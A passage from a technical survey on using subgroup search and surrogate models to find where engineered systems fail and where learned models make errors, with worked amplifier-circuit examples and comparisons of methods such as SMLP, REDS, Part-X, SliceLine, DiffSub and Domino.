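A now has a higher WRAcc than B only because the engineers sampled it more. If they divided the next 100 runs in proportion to the new scores, A would get 69 instead of 42, which would raise its score again. A's lift falls because the extra failures raise the base rate.

The last column corrects for the uneven sampling by giving each sample a weight:

w(x) = p(x) / q(x).

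Here p is the density of settings that the engineers want the table to represent, such as an even spread, and q is the density they sampled from. In the example, each sample in A gets a weight of 60 / 160 = 0.375 and every other sample keeps a weight of 1. A then counts as 60 samples with 42 failures, as before.

If the engineers kept only the 100 new runs, q would be zero outside A, and no weights could recover the base rate. The new runs also add little to estimates about the whole space. A common formula for the equivalent number of equally weighted samples, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), gives 1,039 here, so the 100 new runs count for about 39. All 160 samples in A count fully toward the estimate of A's precision.

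An engineer training a surrogate may want the opposite weights. The extra samples already make errors in A count more during training, which helps if the surrogate must be accurate there.

### SMLP's refinement loop

Brauße and colleagues require the surrogate to be accurate only enough for the task, not everywhere, so that an answer from the surrogate also holds for the system. Their refinement loop therefore takes new samples around each stable witness that the solver finds. The first design usually leaves few training samples near the witness, so the surrogate may well be wrong there. If the real system also fails there, the search has succeeded. Otherwise, the engineer retrains the surrogate with the new measurements, and the solver searches again. According to Brauße and colleagues, a wider neighbourhood raises the chance of reproducing the failure on the system.

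Retraining may not remove a false alarm such as point B in the amplifier example, where the linear surrogate predicts 6.08 volts but the measured voltage is 5.83. If the engineer adds this measurement to the four training corners and refits the surrogate, the prediction at B falls only to 6.03. The refitted surrogate still predicts 6.08 volts with Rb2 at 56 instead of 55, where the circuit stays below 5.9, so the solver could return that setting as the next false alarm.

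Brauße and colleagues suggest giving samples from the neighbourhood a higher weight in training. With a weight of 5 on the measurement at B, the refitted line predicts 5.93 volts at B and 5.99 with Rb2 at 56, so both false alarms disappear. Five separate measurements close to B would have about the same effect. However, the prediction at point A, where the circuit really does fail, falls from 5.91 to 5.77 volts, further from the measured 6.06. A straight line cannot fit both points well, so the engineer would need a more flexible surrogate as well as more samples.

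If the solver finds no stable witness, the surrogate may still have missed a real failure. The engineer can then make the requirement stricter, the neighbourhood smaller, or both, and search again. A run of the system still counts as a failure only if it violates the original requirement. In Brauße and colleagues' example, the engineer tightens the requirement from y ≥ 3 to y ≥ 3.01. In the amplifier, suppose designers cap Rb2 at 35 kilohms. The original surrogate's highest prediction is then 5.91 volts, at point A, so the solver finds no setting above the 6-volt limit. If the engineer lowers that limit to 5.85 volts, A becomes a stable witness, because the lowest prediction within 0.5 kilohms of it is 5.87 volts. When the amplifier is run at A, the output measures 6.06 volts, which violates the original 6-volt limit.

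This failure would be very hard to find by random sampling, since only about 0.03% of the remaining combinations of the two resistances fail. But a design that always includes the corners of the input space would also have found it, because A is now a corner. Brauße and colleagues mention corner cases as a useful part of an initial design.

Deciding when to stop tightening the limit is harder. If the surrogate were never wrong by more than 0.4 volts and predicted at most 5.6 volts everywhere, the circuit could not exceed 6 volts. But engineers rarely know such a bound on the error, and a stricter limit produces more false alarms. In practice, the search may end when the budget for real runs is used up.

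SMLP can use the same loop in optimization to check whether the system reaches the performance level that the solver has proved for the surrogate.

### Labelling new points with a surrogate

The refinement loop uses real runs to correct the surrogate. Another approach is to rely on the surrogate instead of doing more runs, as in Arzamasov and Böhm's random-forest method, REDS (Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios). The forest gives each of 100,000 new settings, spread evenly over the input space, either a binary label (0 or 1) or a probability of failure. PRIM then peels thin strips from these points instead of the original runs.

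Arzamasov and Böhm compared REDS with ordinary PRIM on 32 test functions and an electricity grid simulation, repeating each experiment 50 times. These are the averages, with REDS using probabilities as labels.

| | PRIM, 400 runs | REDS, 400 runs | PRIM, 1,600 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 81.1% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
| Overlap of regions from two separate tables | 42.6% | 51.0% | 47.2% |
| Conditions in excess of the inputs that matter | 2.78 | 0.37 | 2.18 |

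REDS with 400 runs did at least as well as PRIM with 1,600, hence the average saving of 75%. The last row covers only the 19 functions in which some inputs have no effect. On these functions, PRIM restricted two or three inputs too many, which could lead an engineer to look for causes that do not exist.

Arzamasov (2020), in *Comprehensible and Robust Knowledge Discovery from Small Datasets*, explains the gain by looking at a single strip. With 400 runs, a 5% strip contains about 20. If 8% of the settings in the strip fail, the share among 20 runs is typically off by about 0.06, almost as much as the share itself, so PRIM often removes the wrong strip. The forest's 100,000 points put about 5,000 in the strip, and the typical error fell to about 0.014. In general, REDS estimates a strip better than PRIM if

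average of (μ − μ′)² < μ(1 − μ) / n,

where μ is the true share of failures in the strip, μ′ is the share that the forest predicts, and n is the number of real runs in the strip. As the box shrinks, n falls and PRIM's estimates get worse.

Probabilities help because they carry more information than a pass or fail. For the grid simulation, PRIM found a better region using 200 points labeled with the forest's probabilities than using the 400 real results on which the forest had trained.

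Labelling more points does not reduce the forest's own error, but that error does not always matter. On one function with 20 inputs, the forest's estimates were less accurate than PRIM's for all 40 possible first strips, yet REDS found far better regions, with 92% precision against PRIM's 69% at 1,600 runs. Three of the strips were clearly the best to remove. A different strip ranked first 26% of the time in PRIM's small samples, but only 0.3% of the time with the forest's labels. The forest's errors did not change the order of the strips, which is all PRIM uses to choose one.

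Errors concentrated in one place are more dangerous. If a small failure region contains two of the 400 runs, and the forest averages them with the passing runs around them, it will predict a low probability of failure for every new point in that region. PRIM will then miss the region however many points the forest labels. A false region can look as clean as a real one, because its labels all come from the same model. Twenty real runs inside the region would be a good check. If its precision is 0.93 according to the labels, about 19 of the 20 should fail. If only 10 do, the forest greatly overestimates the failure rate there.

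The evenly spread points can also cause errors, even with a perfect surrogate. Arzamasov warns about this for measured data, where some combinations of inputs may be rare or never occur. If a fan always speeds up with the temperature, the evenly spread points will include many hot settings with a slow fan, and the search may report a region that no real machine enters. Arzamasov's extension, REDS+, draws the new points from an estimate of the real distribution, which improved the regions in most of the experiments. If unlabelled measurements of the inputs are available, the forest can label those.

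Arzamasov points out that REDS could be combined with active learning to choose the next real runs, which REDS does not do itself. Active learning selects the samples that would improve a model most. It needs a measure of uncertainty, which a random forest provides but PRIM does not. An engineer could, for example, run the system where the probability of failure predicted by the forest is close to one half.

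### Running only the doubtful tests

Jodat and colleagues use a surrogate's label only when it seems reliable. Each test has a numeric margin, which is positive for a pass and negative for a failure. The program generates a random test and uses the surrogate to predict its margin. If adding or subtracting the surrogate's mean error would not change the prediction's sign, the program stores the predicted result. Otherwise, it runs the system and retrains the surrogate. With a mean error of 2, a predicted margin of 8 counts as a pass, but a predicted margin of −1 requires running the system.

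The real runs therefore gather near the predicted boundary between passes and failures. In the amplifier example, the surrogate's mean error at points A, B and C is 0.28 volts, and all three predictions are within 0.1 volts of the limit, so the program would run the circuit at all three. This would correct the wrong predictions at A and B. At 50 and 70 kilohms, where the surrogate predicts 7.89 volts, the program would record a failure without running the circuit.

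An individual error can be much larger than the mean error, so some stored labels will be wrong. Jodat and colleagues reduced this problem by training seven kinds of surrogate and always using the one with the lowest current error. On 12 fast-running test problems, an average of about 1.4% of the labels were wrong. As in REDS, a surrogate could still be confidently wrong about a whole region, and the program would then never run the system there.

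They compared this strategy with two that deliberately sample the boundary. One grows a regression tree and picks the two leaves whose average margins are closest to zero, one positive and one negative. It then samples within 5% of the value of each cut on the paths to those leaves, so a cut at 20 gives new tests between 19 and 21. The width of this band depends on the units, because a cut at 20 degrees Celsius gives a band 2 degrees wide, while the same temperature in kelvin gives one 29 degrees wide. The other strategy fits a logistic regression, draws a few random candidates and runs the one closest to the predicted boundary.

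The comparison covered 16 requirements, 15 for aerospace control models from Lockheed Martin and one for software that manages network traffic. One run of the network system took about four and a half minutes. Every strategy used half its budget on the same kind of initial sample. When failures were rare, this sample included extra tests between known failures. A rule learner then turned each set of tests into rules for predicting failures. Below, recall is the share of all failures that the rules predict.

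| Strategy | Precision | Recall | Requirements with significantly better accuracy than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate labels, real runs when in doubt | 72% | 88% | 14 of 16 |
| Boundary of a regression tree | 64% | 85% | 9 of 16 |
| Boundary of a logistic regression | 62% | 87% | 7 of 16 |
| Random tests | 57% | 83% | – |

Sampling the boundary helped, but easily obtained labels across the whole space helped more. Even so, at a precision of 72%, more than a quarter of the predicted failures would turn out to pass.

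On the four slow-running requirements, Jodat and colleagues also tested a method that grows a decision tree and runs one new test in each leaf, regardless of the leaf's size or failure rate. The surrogate method did slightly better, with 76% precision against 73% and 85% recall against 83%. In 2018, Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues also used decision trees to test driver-assistance systems. They alternated an evolutionary search for dangerous traffic scenes with a decision tree that identified where these scenes were concentrated, and used those areas to guide the search.

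Many of the rules depended on the second half of the budget. For an aircraft autopilot, the manufacturer's handbook confirmed 47 rules about inputs that are bound to fail, such as trying to climb with the nose down and too little throttle. None of the 47 could have come from the initial samples alone. For the network system, an expert approved seven rules, only two of which could have come from the initial samples. One of the seven gave a combined limit for three classes of traffic, which the expert could not have worked out from experience and existing tests. More random tests might also have revealed some of these rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the surrogate.

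### Dividing the space with Part-X

*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) starts with a different problem, namely what engineers can conclude when a search finds no failures. The program divides the whole input space into boxes and tries to classify each as passing or failing. Each box has its own Gaussian process, a surrogate that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so a sudden jump in the response in one box does not distort the predictions in the others.

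In every undecided box, Part-X spreads some runs evenly and then adds more where the model suggests the worst result might be. It then calculates a range for the margin at many points in the box, which is the model's prediction plus or minus a multiple of its uncertainty. The box counts as failing if the whole range is below zero at every point, and as passing if the whole range is above zero at every point. Otherwise, Part-X cuts the box into equal parts along a randomly chosen feature and repeats the process until the boxes reach a minimum size or the budget runs out.

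The boxes that it has already classified share a fixed number of further runs, in proportion to their average predicted probability of failure:

I = (1 / volume of the box) × ∫ P(margin at x < 0) dx.

For the table of 1,000 samples, this rule would allocate 100 runs as about 34 to A, 16 to B, 49 to C and almost none to the rest of the space. As with lift, the size of a region makes no difference. New results can return a box to the undecided group, but a box gets few of these runs if the model wrongly predicts a low probability of failure there. Part-X also distributes any leftover runs by volume, which provides some protection against this.

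The output is a set of failing boxes and an estimate of how much of the input space they fill. Pedrielli and colleagues also give bounds on the misclassified volume. For a single box with n samples, they use a general result from learning theory. With a probability of at least 1 − α, the error rate is no more than

(ln(1/p) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where p is a probability that comes from the box's own model. If p is 0.5 and α is 0.05, the bound is about 14% for 100 samples and 1.9% for 1,000. The guarantee for a group of boxes multiplies one minus this bound over all of them, so ten boxes with 100 samples each leave a guaranteed probability of only about 22%. The true reliability may be much higher, but a useful guarantee needs many more runs than a search for a single failure.

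The guarantee also depends on the local models. Pedrielli and colleagues assume that each model passes a cross-validation check and that its smoothness parameters are known, but in practice the program would have to estimate those parameters from the samples. A narrow failure region between the samples could violate these assumptions without showing up in the data.

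## Finding regions where the learned model itself is wrong

REDS, Part-X and SMLP's solver all depend on a learned model's predictions at settings where nobody has run the system. An engineer can use subgroup search to find where that model is unreliable by changing the target from the system's response to the model's error. In this section, a failure is a large gap between prediction and measurement, or a misclassification, whether or not the system works at that setting.

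### Good responses with bad predictions

The linear surrogate of the amplifier trained on the four corners of the Rb1 and Rb2 ranges. Here are eight other settings.

| Rb1 (kΩ) | Rb2 (kΩ) | Measured voltage | Predicted voltage | Predicted minus measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 25 | 4.28 | 4.79 | +0.52 |
| 80 | 27 | 4.15 | 4.63 | +0.49 |
| 90 | 26 | 3.81 | 4.31 | +0.50 |
| 100 | 26 | 3.59 | 4.03 | +0.44 |
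| 50 | 45 | 6.80 | 6.47 | −0.33 |
| 50 | 55 | 7.40 | 7.04 | −0.36 |
| 120 | 45 | 4.39 | 4.56 | +0.17 |
| 140 | 50 | 4.28 | 4.30 | +0.02 |

The circuit exceeds its 6-volt limit only in the two rows where Rb1 is 50, and the surrogate's error there is within the tolerance of 0.4 volts. A search for bad responses would return those two rows, while a search for errors above the tolerance would return the first four, which fit the description "Rb1 from 70 to 100 and Rb2 at most 27". Everywhere in that box, the circuit works, at about 3.5 to 4.5 volts, but the surrogate's prediction is 0.42 to 0.55 volts too high. A designer who only needs to stay below 6 volts can ignore this error, but one who uses the surrogate to set the voltage to 4 volts can't.

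As in the first amplifier example, the errors have to be measured on rows outside the training data, because errors on the training rows are misleadingly small. If there are too few runs to set some aside, cross-validation can provide an error for every row. The program divides the table into, say, ten parts, trains a model on nine of them, predicts the tenth, and repeats this until it has predicted every part.

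These errors come from ten slightly different models, each trained on less data than the final one. This hardly matters unless there are very few rows, as opposed to a thousand. For example, if the engineer leaves out one corner of the amplifier table at a time, the error is 0.90 volts at every corner, although the surrogate trained on all four corners is off by at most 0.55 volts anywhere in the two ranges.

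### Signed error, absolute error or loss

The choice of error measure can change which region ranks first. In the amplifier table, the first four rows have the largest absolute errors, averaging 0.49 volts. If the engineer searches for the most negative signed errors, the two rows with Rb1 at 50 rank first. The surrogate's predictions are too low there. When high voltages are bad, this is the dangerous direction because it can hide a violation, as at point A in the first example. As with responses, signed errors in opposite directions can cancel out in a region's average.

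Squared error gives more weight to rare, large errors, so one error of 0.6 volts counts as much as four of 0.3 volts. Percentage error gives more weight to regions with small responses. The error in the table's first row is 12% of the measured voltage, compared with 5% for the row at 7.40 volts.

The error target for a classifier can similarly be defined in different ways. The simplest is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one. *Understanding model performance* (Almeida, 2025) uses the distance between the true class, 0 or 1, and the predicted probability of class 1. If a part passes (class 0) and the model gave it a 95% chance of failing, the error is 0.95. At 55%, the error would be 0.55, although the simpler target would be 1 in both cases. The distance also counts uncertainty as error, so a correct prediction made with 55% confidence still scores 0.45.

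### Comparing whole error distributions

The mean-shift scores described earlier work unchanged when the numeric response is absolute error. Almeida uses the version with a square root and argues that domain experts can understand "a 30% higher average error" more easily than a statement about distributions.

An average can hide a lot, however. Pimentel, Azevedo and Torgo, in *Subgroup mining for performance analysis of regression models*, compare all the errors inside a region with all the errors in the table. They call the results error distribution rules, and find them as follows:

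1. Compute an error for every row by ten-fold cross-validation.
2. Cut each numeric feature into five bins, at the 10th, 35th, 65th and 90th percentiles.
3. List every combination of bins that contains at least a minimum share of the rows, such as 5%.
4. Keep a region if its errors pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test against the errors in the whole table, typically with a p-value of at most 0.05.
5. Drop a region if it differs too little from a broader one that contains it.

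The test in step 4 uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

D is the largest absolute difference, over all error values e, between the share of errors up to e in the region and the share of errors up to e in the table.

If 70% of all errors are at most 0.2 volts, but only 30% of errors in the region are, then D is at least 0.4. Like AtomSD's divergence, the test picks out unusually good regions as well as bad ones.

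The gap needed to pass the test also depends on the region's size. If the overall distribution is treated as known, a region with 10 rows needs a gap of about 0.41 to pass at the 0.05 level, while one with 400 rows needs only about 0.07. A large region can therefore pass with a difference too small to matter in practice, so the box plots that Pimentel and colleagues draw for each region are at least as useful as the p-value.

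They applied the method to 19 datasets with 167 to 8,192 rows, using four kinds of model on each: a neural network, gradient boosting (which adds up many small trees), a random forest and a support vector machine. The most interesting result comes from 198 water samples. When oxygen, phosphate or ammonium was in a certain middle range, the gradient boosting model's errors looked much like its errors overall. When all three were in those ranges at once, at least three quarters of the samples had errors above the overall median. Checking one feature at a time would have missed this, and a beam search might have dropped all three conditions before combining them.

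In other regions, the errors were similar for every model. In a dataset of 500 university applicants, for example, all four models had unusually large errors for the 145 with grade averages between 7.64 and 8.27. Almeida suspects the data when several models fail in the same region, and the model's structure or settings when only one fails. This is a reasonable first guess, but models that all lack the same important feature would also fail together.

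The method can also return far too many regions. On a fuel-consumption dataset with 37 features, Pimentel and colleagues raised the minimum share of rows per region from 5% to 35% to reduce the number, and about 580 regions remained. They also acknowledge that the bins and thresholds depend on the user's judgment. Their examples show what kinds of regions the method can find, but they did not test how many of those regions would also have large errors on new data.

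### From SCaPE to slice finding

For classifiers, this line of work goes back at least to SCaPE (Wouter Duivesteijn and Julia Thaele, 2014), which looks for regions where a two-class classifier ranks the cases unusually well or badly. For each positive case, it counts the negative cases with a higher score, then averages these counts to get the average ranking loss. If two positive cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and three negative cases score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the counts are 0 and 1, and the loss is 0.5. According to Almeida, SCaPE's regions had only one condition each, so it could not find errors that depend on a combination of features.

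A ranking loss of this kind also depends on the balance of classes in the region. If a region had twice as many negative cases with the same spread of scores, the loss would double, even though the classifier would separate the classes equally well. *SubROC* (2025) identifies such effects of class balance and region size, both for this loss and for two standard measures based on the area under a curve. It also derives upper bounds that let the search skip regions, as described earlier for WRAcc. Almeida avoids measures of this type because they are unstable in small regions, and prefers an error that can be computed for each row separately.

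Yeounoh Chung and colleagues took a different approach in 2019 with Slice Finder, which made "slice" a common name for a subgroup on which a model does badly. Slice Finder compares the errors in a slice with those in the rest of the table. A slice qualifies if the difference is large enough relative to the spread of the errors and passes a t-test, and if no broader slice already qualifies. Slices with fewer conditions come first.

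That last requirement keeps the list short but can leave out the subsets with the highest error rates. If "temperature above 80" qualifies with an error rate of 15%, Slice Finder does not search its subsets, so it would miss "temperature above 80 and voltage below 0.9" even if the error rate there were 60%. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) give this as one reason for replacing the rule with a single score in *SliceLine*.

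### How SliceLine scores and skips slices

SliceLine works for classifiers and for regression models, as long as every row has an error of zero or more, such as a squared error. Its score is

score = α × (e_S / e_0 − 1) − (1 − α) × (N / n − 1),

where e_S is the average error in the slice, e_0 is the average error in the whole table, N is the number of rows in the table and n is the number in the slice. The first part rewards large errors and the second penalizes small slices. The whole table scores 0, and the program returns only slices with a score above 0 and at least a minimum number of rows, by default 32 or 1% of the table, whichever is larger.

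Suppose a table has 1,000 held-out rows with an average error of 0.2 volts.

| Slice | Rows | Average error | Score, α = 0.8 | Score, α = 0.9 | Score, α = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 0.80 V | −2.40 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| Q | 100 | 0.50 V | −0.60 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| R | 400 | 0.25 V | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

P ranks first at α = 0.95 and Q at α = 0.9, while at α = 0.8 the program would return none of them. No slice can score above 0 at α = 0.5, although the published algorithm lists that value as its default and Sagadeeva and Boehm describe it as balanced. Even a slice that contained all the error in the table would have an average error only N / n times the overall average, so the two parts of the formula would cancel. An engineer who gets an empty list should raise α before concluding that the model has no weak spots.

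The program finds the best slices without scoring every combination of conditions. A slice with two conditions lies inside two parent slices, each with one of those conditions. It therefore has no more rows than the smaller parent and no more total error than the parent with less error, and its largest single error is no larger than the largest in either parent. The program uses these three limits to calculate the highest score the combination could have.

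Take α = 0.95 and the same 1,000 rows. Suppose "temperature above 80" has 150 rows with a total error of 45 volts and a largest error of 0.6, and "voltage below 0.9" has 120 rows with a total of 12 volts and a largest error of 0.4. The combination has at most 12 volts of error. In the best case, all of it falls on the minimum of 32 rows, an average of 0.375 volts. The score would then be

0.95 × (0.375 / 0.2 − 1) − 0.05 × (1,000 / 32 − 1) = −0.68.

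This is below 0, so the program skips the combination and every narrower slice inside it without looking at the data again. Like SD-Map and BSD, it also skips combinations that cannot enter the current list of results. The search is exact only over the chosen bins.

Debugging often means changing the data, retraining and searching again. Zoepffel, Dionysio and Boehm point out in *Incremental SliceLine for Iterative ML Model Debugging under Updates* that retraining can start from the previous model, which made the repeated slice search the new bottleneck. Incremental SliceLine keeps the sizes and errors of slices from the last search and uses them to skip more of the next search. It returns the same slices up to ten times faster.

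### Particular kinds of error, and the bins that hide them

An overall error rate combines different kinds of mistakes. DivExplorer lets the user pick a statistic, such as the false-positive rate, and calculates its divergence for each region above a minimum size. The divergence is the rate in that region minus the rate in the whole table. DivExplorer collects the necessary counts while a standard algorithm lists the frequent combinations of conditions.

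*A Hierarchical Approach to Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (Pastor, Baralis and de Alfaro, 2023) shows that the bins matter a great deal here, using data on Florida defendants whose risk of reoffending had been predicted by a commercial program. The false-positive rate is the share of defendants rated high risk among those who did not reoffend.

| Region | Share of defendants | False-positive rate |
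|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 8.8% |
| More than 3 prior offences | 29% | 21.9% |
| More than 8 prior offences | 11% | 38.4% |
| Under 27 | 31% | 15.5% |
| Under 27 and more than 3 prior offences | 5% | 37.7% |

If the bins for prior offences only separate people with more than eight from everyone else, the search cannot find the last region. The closest region it could form is people under 27 with more than eight prior offences, who make up 1% of the table and fall below a 5% minimum. Wide bins would solve that problem but hide the high rate among people with more than eight offences. Pastor and colleagues build a small tree for each numeric feature and let the search use the ranges at every level, so that a condition can use a narrow range on its own and a wide one when combined with other conditions. Intel's feature range analysis uses overlapping ranges for much the same reason.

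### Letting the analyst steer

The right balance between error rate, size and simplicity depends on the task, so *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) lets the analyst change the weight of each during the search. The tool runs inside a programming notebook. It samples rows, runs a beam search for regions that contain each one, and re-ranks the results instantly when the analyst changes the weights. The analyst can also switch single conditions on and off to see which matter. Divisi searches one part of the data and reports error rates from another, which makes chance findings easier to spot.

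For a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, the top region was married people without capital gains or losses. The model was wrong for 25.3% of them, compared with 11.6% of everyone. They made up 38% of the data, so about 83% of the errors were in this region, and the error rate elsewhere was about 3%.

Thirteen data scientists tried Divisi on a survey of airline passengers. Eight of them noticed that a model of passenger satisfaction was often wrong about people outside the loyalty programme. Seven spent time ranking regions both by how common the outcome of interest was within them and by how much of its total they contained, and one realized from the tool's map of the data that the chosen regions still left out many of the errors. Five wondered whether a condition had appeared by chance or through a spurious correlation, but the tool could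 not show which. Sivaraman and colleagues did not test whether anyone built a better model afterwards.

Search methods also differ in how well their regions match the model's errors. Almeida compared a beam search with Slice Finder and a decision-tree method on the errors of logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. The beam search had the best average rank on four of five datasets, and Slice Finder had the best on the fifth. On the largest dataset, with 253,680 rows, the beam search took about 7 seconds, Slice Finder 22 minutes and the tree method 49 minutes. Methods ranked higher when their regions together captured more misclassified rows and fewer correctly classified ones. This is a sensible goal, but Slice Finder was designed for a different one.

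### Uncertain regions

All of these methods need the true response for every row. Du, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Exceptional Model Mining*, search for regions where the model is unusually uncertain instead. They use conformal prediction, which gives each new input an interval that contains the true response with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a regression model it works in three steps:

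1. Train the model to predict a lower and an upper limit for the response.
2. On separate calibration rows, measure how far each true response lies outside its limits, counting the distance as negative if it lies inside.
3. Find the value that about 90% of these distances do not exceed, and move both limits outwards by that amount, or inwards if it is negative.

The search then ranks regions by their average interval length relative to the whole table's. For California house prices, the average interval was about 279,000 dollars long, but it was 397,000 in districts with high incomes and houses older than about 46 years. For a classifier, a set of possible classes replaces the interval. In one region of a dataset of news articles, the set contained all ten classes.

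A long interval suggests that the model may be wrong in a region, but it doesn't show that it is, because the length depends only on the predicted limits and one common correction, not on the measured response at that setting. Intervals can be 2 volts long in a region where the model's predictions are never off by more than 0.1 volts. They can also be short where the model is often wrong. Suppose 90% of 1,000 intervals contain the true response, as intended. A region with 50 rows could have short intervals of which only 60% contain it, giving 20 misses. If the other 950 rows had 80 misses, the total would be 100 and coverage for the whole table would still be 90%, but a search for long intervals would not find the region where coverage is only 60%.

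The search also needs a conformal method whose interval lengths vary across inputs. A simpler version adds the same margin to every prediction, so all the intervals are equally long and the search cannot find the regions where errors are larger.

Interval length is still practical for surrogates because, once the calibration is done, an engineer can compute it for any number of new settings without running the system. A few real runs in the most uncertain region would then show whether the errors there are large. On rows that already have measurements, the engineer can search for misses directly by setting the target to 1 whenever the true response lies outside its interval.

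### Where two models differ

A region with large errors may be hard for every available model. An engineer choosing between two models needs to know where one does better than the other. For regression, Pimentel and colleagues use the difference between the two absolute errors as the target:

|error of model 1| − |error of model 2|.

The neural network was more accurate than the support vector machine on the water samples overall, but less accurate on those with low phosphate and moderate oxygen.

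Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, treat the problem more generally, as a search for regions where two populations differ. The populations can be men and women, treated and untreated patients, or the results of two models. Their program, DiffSub, maximizes

(size of the region)^γ × (difference between the two outcome distributions) − λ × (dependence on other features).

The size is the geometric mean of the region's shares of the two populations, so a region that is nearly empty in one of them scores badly. The last term penalizes regions in which the outcome still varies a lot with the features. In a comparison of men and women, for example, such variation could create a gap that comes from a difference in age or income. When two models predict the same rows, the features are the same for both, so the term mainly keeps the region uniform. DiffSub starts with soft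 boundaries, adjusts them step by step to raise the score, and gradually sharpens them into ordinary intervals, so it does not need bins.

Xu and Vreeken trained logistic regression and gradient boosting on the census income data. DiffSub found a region of people without a PhD whose capital gains were between $2,609 and $95,725. Logistic regression misclassified 20% of them and gradient boosting 3%. About two thirds of them had high incomes, compared with a quarter of the whole population, and logistic regression, a linear model, evidently could not fit such a sharp change.

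Divisi's region in the same census data, found using a different model, consisted of people with no capital gains. A search for errors can therefore find quite different regions from a search for differences between models, and only the search for differences indicates where switching models would help. DiffSub returns a single region, which Xu and Vreeken advise treating as a hypothesis to check.

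### What to do with a bad region

Zoepffel and colleagues list three ways to use a bad slice: collecting more data there, adding rules, and training a specialized model. We can use the amplifier to compare them.

The simplest rule is to run the real system instead of the surrogate in the region. The box "Rb1 from 70 to 100 and Rb2 at most 27" covers only 1.3% of the combinations of the two resistances, so the real system would rarely be needed. Some large errors would remain, such as the one at point C, which lies outside the box. In the census example, the same rule would mean not using the model for 38% of people, which few users would accept.

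More data helps if the model had too few examples in the region and is flexible enough to learn from new ones. The linear surrogate is not flexible enough, as was also the case in the refinement loop. One more measurement at Rb1 = 80 and Rb2 = 25 would reduce its error there only from 0.55 to 0.35 volts. It would also raise the error at Rb1 = 50 and Rb2 = 50 from 0.36 to 0.47 volts, which exceeds the tolerance. If the errors come from noise in the system itself, more data will not remove them.

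A second linear surrogate used only inside the box works much better there. Four runs at the corners are enough to fit it, and its error is below 0.06 volts everywhere in the box. If a better model already exists, the engineer can switch to it. At the rates Xu and Vreeken report, using gradient boosting in their region would prevent 17 errors per 100 people, although the reduction may be smaller on new data because the search chose the region for its large gap.

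Studies that measure the effect of such repairs are harder to find than studies that identify the regions. Pimentel and colleagues leave combining models according to their regions to future work, and Du and colleagues say they mainly aim to help a domain expert understand the model rather than to improve it automatically. An engineer who makes a repair should therefore measure the errors before and after on fresh rows, inside and outside the region, as the extra amplifier measurement shows.

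## When inputs are images or text

Every search so far has used a table whose columns mean something to the engineer, such as temperature or voltage. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels can also be stored as a table row, with 150,528 numbers, but these columns are useless as features. A search might return the region "red value of pixel 30,112 between 0.4 and 0.6", and nobody could tell what those photos have in common. Aiming the camera slightly further left would also change the values in nearly every column, even though the scene is the same. Text has the same problem, because a condition like "the seventh word is *not*" stops holding when a word is added at the start of the sentence.

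If the images come with metadata, such as the time and place of each photo, a slice search can use it, but the metadata may not include the property that matters. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs on X-rays partly by the presence of a chest drain, a device used in treatment. These models often make errors on patients without a drain, and the metadata may not record who has one. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) makes the same point about text, where slicing by metadata requires knowing the relevant categories in advance.

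Some methods therefore group similar samples first and describe each group afterwards. Others first give every sample named attributes, so the data again form a table with meaningful columns. In this section, a failure is a wrong or unsafe answer from the learned model itself.

### Grouping first, describing afterwards

Domino needs a set of labelled images, the classifier's predictions for them and a long list of candidate phrases. It works in three steps:

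1. A network called CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. CLIP learned from images with captions, so it can also embed text, and it places an image close to phrases that describe it.
2. Domino divides the images into groups that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
3. For each group, it subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the average embedding of the group. It then picks the phrase that best matches the difference.

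In step 2, Domino fits the groups by maximizing

sum over images of log [ sum over groups j of P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ ],

where z is the image's embedding, y its true class and ŷ the predicted class. With γ = 0, only appearance counts. A larger γ favours groups with a single type of error, such as false alarms.

The subtraction in step 3 stops the description from merely repeating the class. Suppose a classifier misses birds over water, and each embedding has just two numbers, one for "bird" and one for "water". The average embedding is (0.8, 0.6) in the group and (0.8, 0.1) for all birds. Without the subtraction, "bird" would score higher than "water", 0.8 to 0.6. Subtracting the average for all birds reduces the scores to 0 for "bird" and 0.5 for "water".

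The result is a set of slices, each with a ranking of its images and a descriptive phrase. The phrase does not define the slice the way conditions define a region. A slice can include images that don't fit its phrase and may leave out many that do.

### Planting failures to score recovery

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weak spots, so it is hard to tell how many of them a method has found. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore created 1,235 test cases with known weak spots, using photos, X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each case has a planted slice of one of three types:

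- Rare: a subclass makes up only 1 to 10% of its class in the training data.
- Correlation: the class usually occurs together with something else, as birds do with sky, so the classifier may learn to rely on the wrong one.
- Noisy labels: between 1 and 30% of the labels in a subclass are wrong.

They then trained a classifier and kept the case only if accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on the planted slice. A trained classifier may have other weak spots, and a method would get no credit for finding those. Some cases therefore use simulated predictions, with errors outside the planted slice scattered at random.

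The main score is precision-at-10, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked images that belong to the planted slice. Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%. For photos, Domino's top-ranked phrase out of thousands was the planted slice's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

On correlation slices in photos, the much simpler method of sorting images by true and predicted class did better than Domino. This probably works because, if a classifier has learned to treat sky as a sign of birds, most of the images it mistakes for birds will show sky.

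With trained classifiers, embeddings from CLIP and from a general image network worked about equally well on photos, and both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 points. A classifier that ignores a detail may not represent it at all, in which case grouping its internal values cannot recover that detail.

### Naming the concepts first

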